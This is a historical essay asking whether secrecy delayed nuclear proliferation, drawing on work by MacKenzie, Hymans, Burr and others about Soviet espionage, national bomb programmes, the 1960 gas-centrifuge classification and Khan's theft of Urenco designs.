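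Pakistan is perhaps the best case for the argument. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had tested successfully, yet Pakistani engineers reportedly needed several years to master part of the design. Dennis cites news reports that China also gave them enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he thinks the gift had little effect on how quickly Pakistan's programme progressed. If the reports are accurate, Pakistan had a proven design and the material but lacked the ability to use them. This evidence comes from press reports and American officials' accounts of a secret programme.

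Iraq had money, computing power and a thorough collection of the open literature, and it bought much of the specialised equipment it needed from Western companies. But it still had no bomb after some fifteen years, when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. MacKenzie quotes the verdict that the programme's weak point was a "lack of skilled personnel". Part of the delay also came from Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route to fissile material.

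### Could the world uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense", contrary to a common argument that complete disarmament is impossible. If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the last people with the skills would die without teaching anyone. The textbooks and drawings would survive, but a state that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

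MacKenzie's book sets out the qualifications. Everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, and this knowledge alone can lead a country to start a programme. Before Britain's test in 1952, for example, many people in France had thought that only a superpower could build one. Engineers would also know which approaches had worked, so they would not have to try several at once. Civilian reactors would keep many of the relevant skills alive. Someone who obtained stolen fissile material might also be able to make a crude weapon by taking short cuts, though experts disagree about this. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned in the 1970s that it was possible, but he later put his name to an analysis that gave more weight to the knowledge and skill such a group would need. Teller called the idea of a bomb built secretly in somebody's garage a myth.

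"Uninvented" is too strong a word given so many qualifications, but MacKenzie and Spinardi make a good case that rearmament would be slow, which still matters for disarmament. Some advocates of abolition think disarmed states could deter each other simply by being able to rebuild their weapons. The analyst Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, doubts they could count on this, because weapon design can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long break. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) counts the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the institutions and the supply of materials.

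### Objections to the argument

The designers had reason to exaggerate the role of tacit knowledge. At the time of the interviews, many of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and if weapons depend on judgement, designers need tests to keep that judgement sharp. MacKenzie raises this objection himself. He answers that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. His answer is reasonable but doesn't remove the problem. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, accepts that the importance of such knowledge is always open to debate and that people's views on it tend to follow their interests.

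Most of the designers had also spent their careers on very compact, efficient weapons, which work only within narrow margins. A first bomb can be large and inefficient, which leaves more room for error. Consistent with this, MacKenzie notes that every foreign country's first test up to the mid-1990s seems to have succeeded, which counts against the view that designing a bomb requires learning from someone who has already done it.

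People often cite Livermore itself as a counterexample. When the government founded it in 1952, its cleared staff could read everything on paper at Los Alamos, yet its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Dennis takes this as proof of how hard the work is even with full access to the documents. But Livermore had chosen to test a new type of design rather than copy Los Alamos, so the failures are little evidence of how its novice staff would have done with a proven weapon.

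The length of national programmes is also hard to interpret, because it combines the time spent designing a weapon with the time spent producing fissile material. Apart from Livermore, every programme that MacKenzie and Spinardi discuss had to do both. A country that took five or nine years may have spent most of them waiting for plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody knows how long design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The Nth Country Experiment comes closest to measuring design alone, and it took only three person-years. But it did not include fabrication, which is where much of the tacit knowledge lies.

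Tacit knowledge can also become explicit over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies later built most of that skill into a machine, and users now need only learn to run it. In a nuclear example, *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) reports that Iranian engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges but could not see why many of their machines broke up. They eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat had unbalanced them. Carrigan uses the story to show how much the literature leaves out, but a reply in Physics Today, *Constraining potential bomb builders*, pointed out that she had now put this tacit knowledge into print.

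Tacit knowledge may still be important, but this evidence suggests that lacking it is less of an obstacle to building a bomb. Dennis's conclusion seems about right that a programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but a state that has the resources and makes the bomb a priority will be hard to stop.

### Controlling people instead of papers

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are even partly right, a classified document is less useful to a foreign government than its classification suggests. Its usefulness also depends on who reads it. An experienced team can fill in what the document leaves out, while a weak team may not notice that anything is missing. Stolen documents therefore help most in countries with good physicists and engineers, but those countries are also the best able to build a weapon without them.

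It seems to follow that governments should worry less about papers and more about people who have done the work. The Soviet Union took this approach with China in the late 1950s. It sent experts to help with the Chinese nuclear programme, but according to MacKenzie, the Chinese remembered the weapons designers among them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". China still tested a bomb in 1964, four years after the Soviet experts went home.

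The United States tried to control experienced people on a larger scale after 1991. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left thousands of weapons scientists without secure work, and Washington paid for civilian projects to keep them from selling their skills. Carrigan writes that the feared exodus to hostile states never happened, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all working on nuclear weapons. The American projects may not be the reason, because they made slow progress. Her explanation is that governments rarely want foreigners in such programmes. They usually send their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear laboratories, and then bring them home. South Africa, for example, trained five of its laboratory heads at Argonne, an American national laboratory. The Manhattan Project was a large exception, since it employed many refugees from Europe.

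If Carrigan is right, the programmes for Soviet scientists addressed the wrong risk. The United States and Russia worried about scientists leaving but paid little attention to foreigners coming to study, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Countries do sometimes recruit foreign weapons scientists, however. Dennis reads a 2011 IAEA report as showing that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers a specialised skill.

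Carrigan wants governments to tell the IAEA who is training where, and to apply export controls to knowledge as well as equipment. According to the reply in Physics Today, this would not be enough without censoring published work too, and it would divide the world into people who are allowed the knowledge and people who are not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the problem harder because it promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include learning to handle plutonium in a civilian laboratory. A physicist who learns this keeps the skill even if his government later decides to seek weapons.

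## Did secrecy delay the states that built the bomb after the United States?

Eight states followed the United States in building nuclear weapons and still have them. The table's decision years and project lengths come from *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012), a political scientist's study of why some bomb projects succeed and others fail.

| State | Decision to build | First test or presumed first weapon | Years, by Hymans's count | Main outside help | Main bottleneck |
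| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Espionage; uranium seized in Germany | Uranium |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | 6 | Its scientists' work in the Manhattan Project | Building plutonium plants |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | 6 | Scientists with wartime experience in Canada | Plutonium; wavering governments |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet experts and equipment, until 1960 | Enriched uranium |
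| Israel | 1958 | 1967 or 1973 (no confirmed test) | 15 | A French reactor and reprocessing plant | Plutonium |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | 10 | A Canadian reactor and American heavy water | Political hesitation |
| Pakistan | 1972 | About 1990; first test 1998 | 18 | European centrifuge technology; a Chinese bomb design | Enrichment |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2006 or 2009 | 29 | Soviet training and a research reactor | Plutonium |

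Historians disagree about many of these dates. Stalin approved research on a bomb in 1942, but Hymans counts from the crash programme of 1945. British ministers took their formal decision to build a bomb in January 1947. End dates are harder to settle than start dates. Analysts traditionally counted a state as nuclear from its first test, but Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, notes that many now count from when it has enough fissile material for a bomb. His own figures use the first successful test or, for a state that did not test, the year it had usable weapons. By that rule Israel became a nuclear state in 1973, whereas Robichaud, in Asterisk, says 1967. North Korea became one in 2009, because Hymans regards its 2006 test as a failure. The last column is a judgement about what took longest, based on thin evidence for Israel and North Korea.

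### What Soviet spies passed on

American secrecy gave Soviet physicists an early clue to the American bomb project. Physicists had censored themselves to keep the idea of a bomb from the Germans. Georgii Flerov noticed that new papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing in American journals and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start one too. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books retells this story from the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*.

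Soviet intelligence already knew more than Flerov. In 1941, within days of Britain's decision to begin bomb research, an informant in the British civil service told Moscow about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Moscow also obtained a copy of the report to the British government that a bomb was feasible. Britain remained Moscow's main source on the Manhattan Project for a couple of years because the first Soviet attempts to recruit people in the United States failed, as the historian John Earl Haynes recounts for Voices of the Manhattan Project.

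Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge of Soviet nuclear research in late 1942, could read these reports but could not tell his colleagues about them. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, he passed on the contents by suggesting promising lines of research at meetings and seminars. The other physicists then did the research themselves.

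For three years, this information did little to speed up the project. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were meant to trick the Soviet Union into wasting resources. According to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), the country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff in the spring of 1945. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and by 1950 the CIA thought that as many as 460,000 people might be working on the Soviet bomb. This supports Smyth's claim that Hiroshima gave away the main secret, because the Soviet leaders had known about the American project for years but acted on the public news.

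By then, Kurchatov had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs had supplied it in June 1945, with a sketch and the main dimensions. Fuchs's material ranged from early British work on uranium to ideas for a hydrogen bomb, according to New Statesman (2019). Kurchatov decided to follow the American route, but his deputy Iulii Khariton and the other designers could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, so they had to check all of it.

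In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the Soviet bomb possible. Soviet scientists were furious and published the secret record of their own work. They admitted that intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but pointed out that they still had to solve many problems themselves, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*.

The hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because spies hardly helped the Soviet Union build it. Fuchs reported on one American meeting about it, but the ideas discussed there were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Soviet physicists tested their first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, using a different principle from the American one, and a much more powerful weapon in November 1955. The first test came four years after their atomic test of 1949. The atomic bomb had taken them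 about as long with Fuchs's description to guide them, although they had an established nuclear industry by the time they worked on the hydrogen bomb.

### The uranium shortage

Espionage could not supply the Soviet Union with uranium. The known Soviet deposits were in Central Asia, and *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor 2021) describes them as low-grade, scattered and expensive to mine. Soviet scientists had only 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940. The secret police took over the mines in 1944 and forced prisoners to work in them, but still counted only 430 tons of ore in the spring of 1945. Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide that May.

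The United States supplied a little of the Soviets' uranium, the material they most needed. In January 1943, a Soviet purchasing agent tried to order uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid. Officials turned the order down, but General Groves had it filled. He reasoned that the Russians would learn something about the American project from a refusal, and he hoped to trace the shipment to their laboratory. The shipment was only about 300 kilograms and made no great difference.

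There was far more uranium in Germany. In May 1945, Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, went there dressed as secret police colonels to search for it. They found records of a company that had shipped several hundred tons, and Soviet counterintelligence interrogated one of its managers until he named a town called Neustadt. Ten towns in the Soviet zone had that name, and the physicists searched nine of them before finding more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a tannery in the tenth. With another large find north of Berlin, this brought the total to about 300 tons of uranium compounds. Oleynikov calculates that this was enough to start both the first Soviet experimental reactor and the first reactor that made plutonium for bombs. Kurchatov believed the uranium had saved the project a year. Mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany later eased the shortage.

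### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are not much larger than Kurchatov's figure for the German uranium. According to Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, so espionage saved two or three years. In a 1950 interview reported in Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Fuchs had saved between one and two years. History Today cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. New Statesman's claim that the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 largely because of Fuchs is compatible with most of these figures, since even a year's delay would have moved the test to 1950.

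These are informed guesses, and they depend on which part of the project was slowest. If *M* is the time it takes to make the fissile material and *D* the time it takes to design the weapon, and teams work on both at once, the project takes roughly

max(*M*, *D*).

Stolen design information reduces *D*, the time needed to design a bomb, but this brings the bomb forward only if *D* would otherwise have been longer than *M*, the time needed to make the fissile material. The Soviet plutonium reactor did not start until June 1948, fourteen months before the first Soviet test, so a weapon design finished in 1947 would have had to wait for plutonium. Fuchs's description of the bomb saved time only if Soviet designers would have needed until after the summer of 1949 to finish without it. Intelligence that helped Kurchatov choose a route to plutonium reduced *M*, and could have saved more time than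 Fuchs's description.

The American analysts who forecast a Soviet bomb for mid-1953 also concentrated on the material. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article published by the CIA, says they had settled on that date by July 1948, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible, and repeated it five days before the test. The National Security Archive notes that CIA analysts gave the same date again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

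According to Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the analysts had consulted geologists and tried to work out how fast Soviet plants could make plutonium. They had good evidence of a large programme to produce heavy water, which some reactors need. One estimate, in a document from the National Security Archive, was that the Soviet Union could not have enough material for a bomb before mid-1951 if it used only heavy-water reactors. But as Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* points out, the plutonium for the first test came from a graphite reactor. The forecast was therefore wrong at least partly because analysts misjudged Soviet industry, a mistake that Soviet secrecy made easier.

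### Britain after the Manhattan Project

Unlike the Soviet Union, which had stolen documents but few people with experience of the American project, Britain had scientists who had helped to build the bomb. It had since lost access to American work. William Penney, who led the British weapon design, had been at Los Alamos. So had Fuchs, who also helped the British project until his arrest in 1950.

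Britain had documents and experience from the American project, yet it took six years to build the bomb, two more than the Soviet Union. This suggests that other things mattered more. One reason for the delay is that the British had learned mostly about the cheap part of the work. The Americans had welcomed them at Los Alamos but largely kept them away from the plutonium plants at Hanford. Britain had to develop its own reactors and its own process for extracting plutonium, and pay for them while it was still rationing food. The Soviet Union was poorer and had suffered far more in the war, but Stalin gave the bomb unlimited priority and built the plants with prison labour.

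American secrecy probably delayed Britain, because it withheld the engineering of the plants, which the British knew least about. No one can say how long the delay was. A continued partnership would have saved Britain time, but some of the saving would have come from American equipment and material rather than information. In terms of the earlier inequality, British ministers faced the extra cost *S* and decided that the bomb was worth it.

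### France, China, Israel, India and North Korea

Little evidence suggests that a lack of information delayed France. Several French scientists had worked on the wartime atomic project in Canada, and France had its first reactor running by 1948. Hymans dates the decision to build a bomb to 26 December 1954, under Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France. Later prime ministers tried to ignore the decision, but France still tested a bomb on 13 February 1960.

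The Soviet Union helped China build an enrichment plant and in 1957 promised it a sample bomb, but broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China still finished its bomb three years ahead of its original target, according to Hymans in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013). He gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who valued expertise above political reliability and told his scientists that he was their servant. The Soviet withdrawal must have delayed China somewhat, but by then the Chinese had received training and much of the equipment.

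France gave Israel help that the United States would not. French companies supplied a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and French and Israeli scientists worked closely together. One country's secrecy does little to hold back a state that has another supplier. Too little is publicly known about Israel's weapon design to tell whether its scientists ever got stuck on it.

A lack of information or material does not easily explain why India's project took ten years. Of the states in Hymans's study, only India already had separated plutonium when it began its project. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States, and Indian engineers had built the plant that extracted it. Hymans attributes the project's progress to scientists who kept it moving while political leaders had doubts. American publications on reprocessing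 had probably helped India get the plutonium, but India also received a reactor, heavy water and foreign training, so the effect of the publications can't be separated from the effect of the other help.

North Korea took the longest, at 29 years. Its plutonium reactor resembles one that Britain built in the 1950s and described publicly, so copying may have saved it some work. For eight of the 29 years, from 1994 to 2002, it kept the reactor shut under an agreement with the United States. Its first test, in 2006, largely failed. Earlier countries' first tests seem to have worked, so North Korea may have lacked some design knowledge. If so, this delayed it by less than three years, because its next test succeeded.

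### Why did later projects take longer?

More nuclear information became public every decade. If lack of information had been the main obstacle, later projects should have been faster, and many experts expected them to be. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years, even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make nuclear bombs. As late as 2009, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that a determined industrial country could get the bomb in less than three years.

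Hymans found the opposite. He counts 17 states, including the United States, that made a firm decision to build nuclear weapons. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only those of Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria failed. Iran's project, which he dates from 1985, was unfinished when he wrote, and Iran is still not nuclear-armed.

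His averages are roughly right. The individual figures average 7.6 years for the early projects, or 6.7 if Israel had its first weapon in 1967, and 17.3 years for the later ones. But the later average comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. South Africa took five years, less than Britain or France.

The success rates depend on which states Hymans counts as having tried. He leaves out states that only explored the idea, among them Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland before 1970 and Taiwan afterwards. This could bias the comparison, because a project that fails early looks like mere exploration. The data set he started from classed Yugoslavia's 1970s project as exploratory, apparently because it never amounted to anything, but Hymans reclassified it because President Tito had ordered his scientists to build a bomb. If these four states counted as failures, the early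 success rate would be seven out of ten and the later one three out of eleven. That decline is smaller than the one Hymans reports but still large.

His explanation is management. He argues that scientists and engineers work best when they control their own work and political leaders leave technical decisions to them. Strong institutions make it hard for leaders to interfere. In what he calls neopatrimonial states, where power is personal and institutions are weak, leaders can interfere easily, and they tend to do so more when they want the bomb more. Most early projects were in states with strong institutions, and most later ones were in neopatrimonial states. Hibbs (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, similarly concludes that organisation and management will probably decide whether a state gets the bomb.

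Libya, Hymans's simplest example, bought nuclear secrets but had nobody who could use them. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold it a complete kit for a centrifuge enrichment plant and also supplied blueprints for a bomb. Libya made almost no progress, and much of the equipment was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to remove it.

Iraq is the main case study, and Hymans's account of it differs from MacKenzie's. Hymans dates the weapons project to after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and he thinks the bombing prompted the project instead of setting it back. Iraq's scientists started enthusiastically, but their leaders' distrust and bullying wore them down. After nearly a decade and roughly a billion dollars, Iraq had made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

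Several reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) admire the book but doubt that it has enough evidence. Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein mostly left his scientists alone until 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames Iraq's weak industry, its shortage of skilled people and the project's scientific leader, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who insisted on an unproven version of an enrichment method over a proven one. Jafar also compartmentalised information so strictly that his scientists could not easily work together, much as Oppenheimer had feared would happen under Groves. On this account, Iraq's own secrecy helped slow its bomb project.

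Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer, notes that the Soviet Union was the kind of dictatorship that Hymans expects to do badly, yet its project was the second fastest. China was another exception. Fuhrmann also thinks Hymans dismisses political will too quickly, since the speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the war.

Export controls and outside pressure are the main rival explanation. Robichaud argues that India's 1974 test alarmed the major powers into pressing their allies to do without the bomb and drawing up the trigger list. Sanctions and air strikes later added to the risks of a weapons programme. Most of the failed projects ran mainly after 1974, which is consistent with this explanation.

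Hymans replies that this system was weak until the early 1990s, and that the slowdown was well under way before then. Western intelligence services, like the inspectors, had missed Iraq's covert programme. He also doubts that money explains the difference, because the states that failed were on average richer when they started than those that succeeded.

His reply shows that controls could not stop a state from trying, but even a weak control can slow a project. A government that has to hide its purchases buys from smugglers, in small lots, and cannot easily get help when a machine breaks. Hymans himself writes that Iraq came to depend on "unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers", which export controls could be expected to cause. Two of the six failures also involved bombing. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, and the 1991 war exposed and ended Iraq's project, although Hymans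 thinks that Saddam had already given up on his scientists. Management and outside pressure probably both contributed, but 17 projects are too few to measure how much each did. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that political scientists often neglect the technical factors that determine a project's speed, while technical specialists neglect the political ones.

Information plays little role in either explanation. The slowdown shows that decades of disclosure were not enough to make up for the other difficulties, but it does not prove that secrecy never delayed anyone. The countries that tried first included most of the world's leading scientific and industrial powers. Later projects were mostly in countries with less industry and fewer engineers, which might have taken even longer if less had been public.

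Hymans also argues that openness can hinder a bomb project. From the early 1950s, many young Yugoslav scientists trained at Western nuclear laboratories, where they learned things useful for building a weapon. They also learned that many leading scientists disliked nuclear weapons and that their own careers would go better abroad. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers emigrated, including important members of Tito's nuclear programme. The physicist Ivan Supek stayed and became a prominent campaigner against the bomb. Hymans therefore opposes a return to the restrictions of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which he thinks failed even in their own time.

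Fuhrmann accepts that this may have happened in Yugoslavia but struggles to think of another case. He writes that India clearly gained from peaceful nuclear assistance, and that Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have had a better chance of building a bomb if more of their scientists had trained abroad.

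## Did classifying the gas centrifuge stop its spread?

In 1960 the United States set out to classify the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, specifically to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Earlier American secrecy had served several purposes. With the centrifuge, officials worried mainly about smaller countries, and a government contractor estimated how long those countries would need with and without American knowledge. This episode is the most direct test of whether secrecy prevents proliferation, but an imperfect one, because officials combined secrecy with export controls and researchers had already published a good deal about centrifuges.

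### Why centrifuges worried officials

A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall slightly more than the uranium-235 does. Operators can then draw off gas with a slightly larger share of uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a "cascade", in which each stage further enriches the product of the one before.

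The United States already enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which took enormous plants and a lot of electricity. In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that a small centrifuge plant would need at most a few per cent as much power. The plant would fit in a modest building and be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. The company concluded that it "would not be too difficult" to build one secretly and make enough material for a few weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). In 1961 an Oak Ridge chemist rated the chances of finding a hidden plant as "very poor".

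Later experience has not made detection much easier. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp wrote in Physics Today (2008) that a centrifuge plant uses about as much electricity for its floor area as a food services facility. They add that a plant built openly is also a risk. One that fuels a single commercial reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and its owner could switch over before other governments could respond.

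### The sale to Brazil and the prisoner from the Soviet Union

The United States had tried to stop the spread of centrifuges once before. In 1954 Brazil wanted some for a national nuclear industry, and Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who led the effort, secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn from Wilhelm Groth, who had worked on centrifuges for Germany's wartime nuclear project. Brazil also openly asked the Allied authorities, who still had powers over West Germany, for permission to buy three small machines from a German firm. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, tells the story from declassified American documents. Alberto and Groth assured the US High Commissioner, James Conant, who had helped to propose the Smyth Report ten years earlier, that nobody planned a bomb. The machines would have needed many years to make enough material for one, but the State Department called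 the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the Allies refused it that November.

The refusal worked only while the occupation lasted. West Germany soon regained control of its exports, and Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later. The refusal was also an export control, not secrecy. Burr found no record of what the three chemists learned.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist who had been a prisoner in the Soviet Union, brought the design of a much better centrifuge to the West from memory. He and another captured scientist, Max Steenbeck, had solved the problems that led the Manhattan Project to give up on centrifuges in 1944, after its trial machines kept breaking down. The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington the next year to describe the Soviet work, and in 1958 it recruited him to reproduce the machine at the University of Virginia.

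Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* that Zippe had no great secret to reveal. He and Steenbeck had made a few clever engineering changes. Kemp, who has written a history of the centrifuge, argues that most of these changes relied on methods dating from around 1900, so the Manhattan Project could have had a working machine. Its centrifuge expert, Jesse Beams, never discovered them, although in 1941 his project received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. If Kemp is right, missing knowledge kept even the United States from a cheap route to enriched uranium for more than a decade. Secrecy did not cause the delay, since for most of that time nobody knew how to make the centrifuge work. But the delay is evidence that a small gap in knowledge can sometimes hold back a rich and determined government.

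Zippe's work in Virginia was unclassified. His final report came out in July 1960, the same month that American officials travelled around Europe asking for secrecy. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, has said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

### The agreement of 1960 and 1961

By 1960 the commission's staff thought West Germany had the most complete centrifuge programme in the world. The Netherlands also had a programme. Both countries wanted to make reactor fuel without depending on American supplies, and both had been developing centrifuges openly. Charles Marshall, the commission's director of classification, had warned in December 1959 that an "unfriendly nation" such as China might one day buy the machines on the open market. American officials believed at least 20 countries could develop the technology.

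By April 1960 the commission had already stopped declassifying its new results, but American secrecy alone would achieve little if the Germans went on publishing. That month the commission's staff recommended agreements with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands on classification, export controls and joint research (National Security Archive, 2022). They also proposed spending about $6 million over three years on American centrifuges.

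Officials saw several ways the plan could fail. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, so secret enrichment research there might look like a hidden bomb programme. Arthur Hartman of the State Department thought German companies would suspect a trick to protect the American monopoly on reactor fuel, and might tell both governments "to go to hell". General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop the centrifuge without classification. John McCone, the commission's chairman, expected secrecy and export controls to "hold the line" only "for a while". He suggested selling so much cheap American reactor fuel that other countries would not bother to make their own. Burr notes that McCone did not explain how this would discourage a government that wanted weapons.

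An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and was surprised to find the Germans receptive. But West German law did not let the government classify this research if the British or Dutch left theirs unclassified. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, pointed out that the Germans had already published widely, even on cascades. He thought the unpublished technical know-how might be the part worth protecting. British experts, who had already classified their own work, were more doubtful, because they thought a country might be able to use the open literature to build an inefficient plant that still made bomb material.

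The talks soon leaked, and in August a trade publication accurately detailed the American request for secrecy, infuriating the Germans. In October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran front-page stories on the centrifuge, one headlined "Cheaper A-Bomb Process is Threat to Arms Control". According to Burr, the coverage made the machine's potential better known around the world. The attempt at secrecy had drawn attention to the subject, as had the missing physics papers that Flerov noticed in 1942.

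West Germany went ahead anyway and announced its decision that October. The Dutch followed early in 1961. The unwritten understanding among the four governments became known as the "gentlemen's agreement", and the Germans later opposed American proposals to make it formal.

McCone had explained the plan to a congressional committee in August 1960. Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the technology could be if the Russians already had it. McCone thought this a fair question. He said that an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the centrifuge if it chose, and that controlling the secret might prove almost impossible, but "it is worth trying". Charles Sullivan of the State Department told the committee that the aim was to classify further developments. Officials were therefore not claiming that they could hide the basic machine, and it would be unfair to judge the policy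 by that standard.

The United States guarded its own improvements closely. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, according to Burr's summary of a 1967 task force report, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and over 500,000 for nuclear weapons. (His notes on the same report give 600 instead of 495.)

### How much time did officials expect to gain?

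In a 1960 report, Union Carbide estimated how long three classes of country would need before they could make highly enriched uranium with centrifuges. It revised the figures in 1964 and added separate estimates for countries with some technical knowledge of American developments. The table uses the figures published by the National Security Archive.

| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate with it |
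| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry | Egypt; Pakistan (in 1964) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The gap between the last two columns is three years for a highly industrial country and two for one with some industry. This is the closest thing in the record to an official estimate of how much delay secrecy would add. It fits the modest claim that secrecy delays a capable state without stopping it. But these are a contractor's forecasts, and "some technical knowledge" could mean almost anything from a rumour to a set of drawings.

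Union Carbide's own work suggests how fast a team could move once it had the basic design. In early 1960 the company had seen no sign that anyone had run even two connected centrifuges. It then assigned a team of no more than 15 people, who worked from the Soviet design. Within 15 months, by Kemp's account, they could make all the parts themselves and had a cascade running. They had American industry behind them, so a poorer country would probably have taken longer. The 1967 task force still supported classification but conceded that a country might make "significant progress" from unclassified information alone.

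Only a handful of countries used centrifuges industrially until the mid-1970s. By then, even the countries in Union Carbide's slowest class could have had a plant if they had started in 1960 with the help the company assumed. Classification may have contributed to the delay, but nobody knows how many more countries would have tried to build one if the four governments had not classified the technology.

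### What Abdul Qadeer Khan stole and what he bought

Limiting the number of American clearances did nothing to prevent the theft of centrifuge designs in the Netherlands, one of the countries that had agreed to keep them secret. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had combined their centrifuge work in Urenco, a consortium founded in 1971 to enrich uranium for reactors. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working for Urenco in the Netherlands when India tested its bomb in 1974. He copied blueprints of its centrifuges and later went home to Pakistan.

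Pakistan used the stolen designs to build a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, which produced the material for its first bomb. The designs were only part of what Pakistan needed, and they may have been a poor choice, even though the case looks like the best example of a leak that gave a country the bomb.

Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it. The plans were also incomplete and inaccurate, and lacked the designers' tacit knowledge of why they had chosen one material or dimension over another. Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler machine, and had to change all their enrichment plans when they switched to Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed their own simple machine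 took two years on average.

On those figures, the theft may have slowed Pakistan down. But the comparison is rough, because countries such as Sweden and Italy, which developed centrifuges independently, had far more industry than Pakistan, and Khan's machine was a more complicated type. Nobody can know how long Pakistan itself would have taken to develop the simple machine, which would be the fair comparison.

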